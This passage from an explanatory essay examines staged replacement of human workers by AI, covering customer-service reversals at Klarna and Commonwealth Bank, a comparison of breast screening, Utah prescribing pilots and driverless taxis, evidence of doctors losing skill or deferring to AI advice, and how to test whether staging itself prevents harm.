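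In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. The company kept its AI assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank reversed its decision. It apologised, said it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant, and let the affected staff keep them.

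The bank could reverse course because most of the people were still there. A company that waits longer may have lost experienced staff and need to train new ones. It could protect itself by leaving jobs unfilled for a few months before abolishing them, and by tracking repeat calls, complaints and overtime as well as the number of calls the bot handles.

### What each organisation required

The table compares the four kinds of work, with the two Utah pilots together.

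| Work | Evidence for the next step | Who decided | How to go back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Results from randomly assigned groups | Researchers ran the trial; health services decide on wider use | Restore the second reader | More cancers found, 44% fewer readings |
| Prescribing | Number of patients, plus reported results | State and company | Restore doctors' approval or end the pilot | Renewals still under full review after seven months; acne pilot began in October |
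| Driverless taxis | Company testing and permit conditions | Company and state agencies | Suspend permits | Fewer injuries reported by Waymo; Cruise suspended |
| Customer service | Work handled and expected savings | Company | Keep or rehire staff | Partial or full reversals |

Only the breast screening trial had a comparison group to show what would have happened without the AI. It also set a limit on missed cancers before anyone knew the results. The Utah agreement sets the length of each stage but doesn't specify how good the results must be. A better rule would require a minimum number of cases and an acceptable result, and would specify in advance which failures would return the work to people.

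### When supervisors lose practice

Staged replacement usually leaves some people in place as a safeguard, but they may lose the skills they need to take over, as Bainbridge feared machine operators would. The most discussed recent evidence comes from doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres began routinely using AI to highlight possible growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

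That is a large drop, with six fewer patients in every 100 having a growth detected. However, the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups of doctors, and the patients may have differed from one period to the other. Critics also noted that the centres did many more examinations after AI arrived, so hurried or tired doctors could explain part of the change. Sánchez treats the result as a signal for further research, because a single study of this kind can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

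The loss also has to be weighed against the benefit of AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital with reliable AI might still find more growths, even if its doctors became somewhat worse at finding them without it. The lost skill would matter most when the AI failed or the hospital stopped using it, because a staged plan depends on people taking over again at that point.

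Supervisors can also make mistakes without having lost any skill. A radiologist who could find a cancer alone may miss it after seeing a low risk score from an AI. Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another study, doctors trained in how AI works still followed its bad advice.

An organisation can measure these problems separately by having supervisors do some cases without AI and others with planted errors in the AI's output. For the invoice agent, the clerk could process a small random batch herself each month before seeing the agent's decisions. This would give her practice and show whether her own accuracy was falling. It would also remind her what ordinary invoices look like, which she may forget if she sees only the cases the agent refers to her.

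### Did staging cause the good results?

None of these cases compared staged replacement with replacing everything at once. MASAI's random assignment provides strong evidence that AI-supported reading caused the extra detection, but its early and late results both came from the same arrangement of one or two readers. Programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI, though without randomised comparisons. The gain therefore more likely came from the software and how radiologists used it than from introducing it in stages.

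The driverless taxi companies Waymo and Cruise needed permits from the same state agencies and received permission for the same expansion on the same day, but their results were very different. This rough comparison shows that passing through formal stages wasn't enough to make an operator safe. It can't isolate what caused the difference, because the companies also differed in their technology, their managers and what they had told officials.

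Careful organisations may also get better results for reasons largely unrelated to staging. They may choose easier work, buy better systems, employ more reviewers or delay a launch when something looks wrong. Weak systems may never get past the early stages, so those that reach the last stage will look good partly because the others have dropped out. This filtering is a benefit of staging, but it doesn't improve the systems that remain.

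The best evidence that a stage itself prevented harm comes from Utah, where doctors could hold back a prescription renewal before it reached the pharmacy, but nobody knows how many of the renewals they questioned would have hurt a patient. To find out what staging adds, a company with many offices could give them all the same agent and randomly choose which offices must meet a pass mark before reducing their checks. The others would reduce their checks on a fixed date. If the first group had fewer costly errors without losing too much of the time saved, that would be evidence for the staging rule itself, because both groups would have the same agent and belong to the same company.
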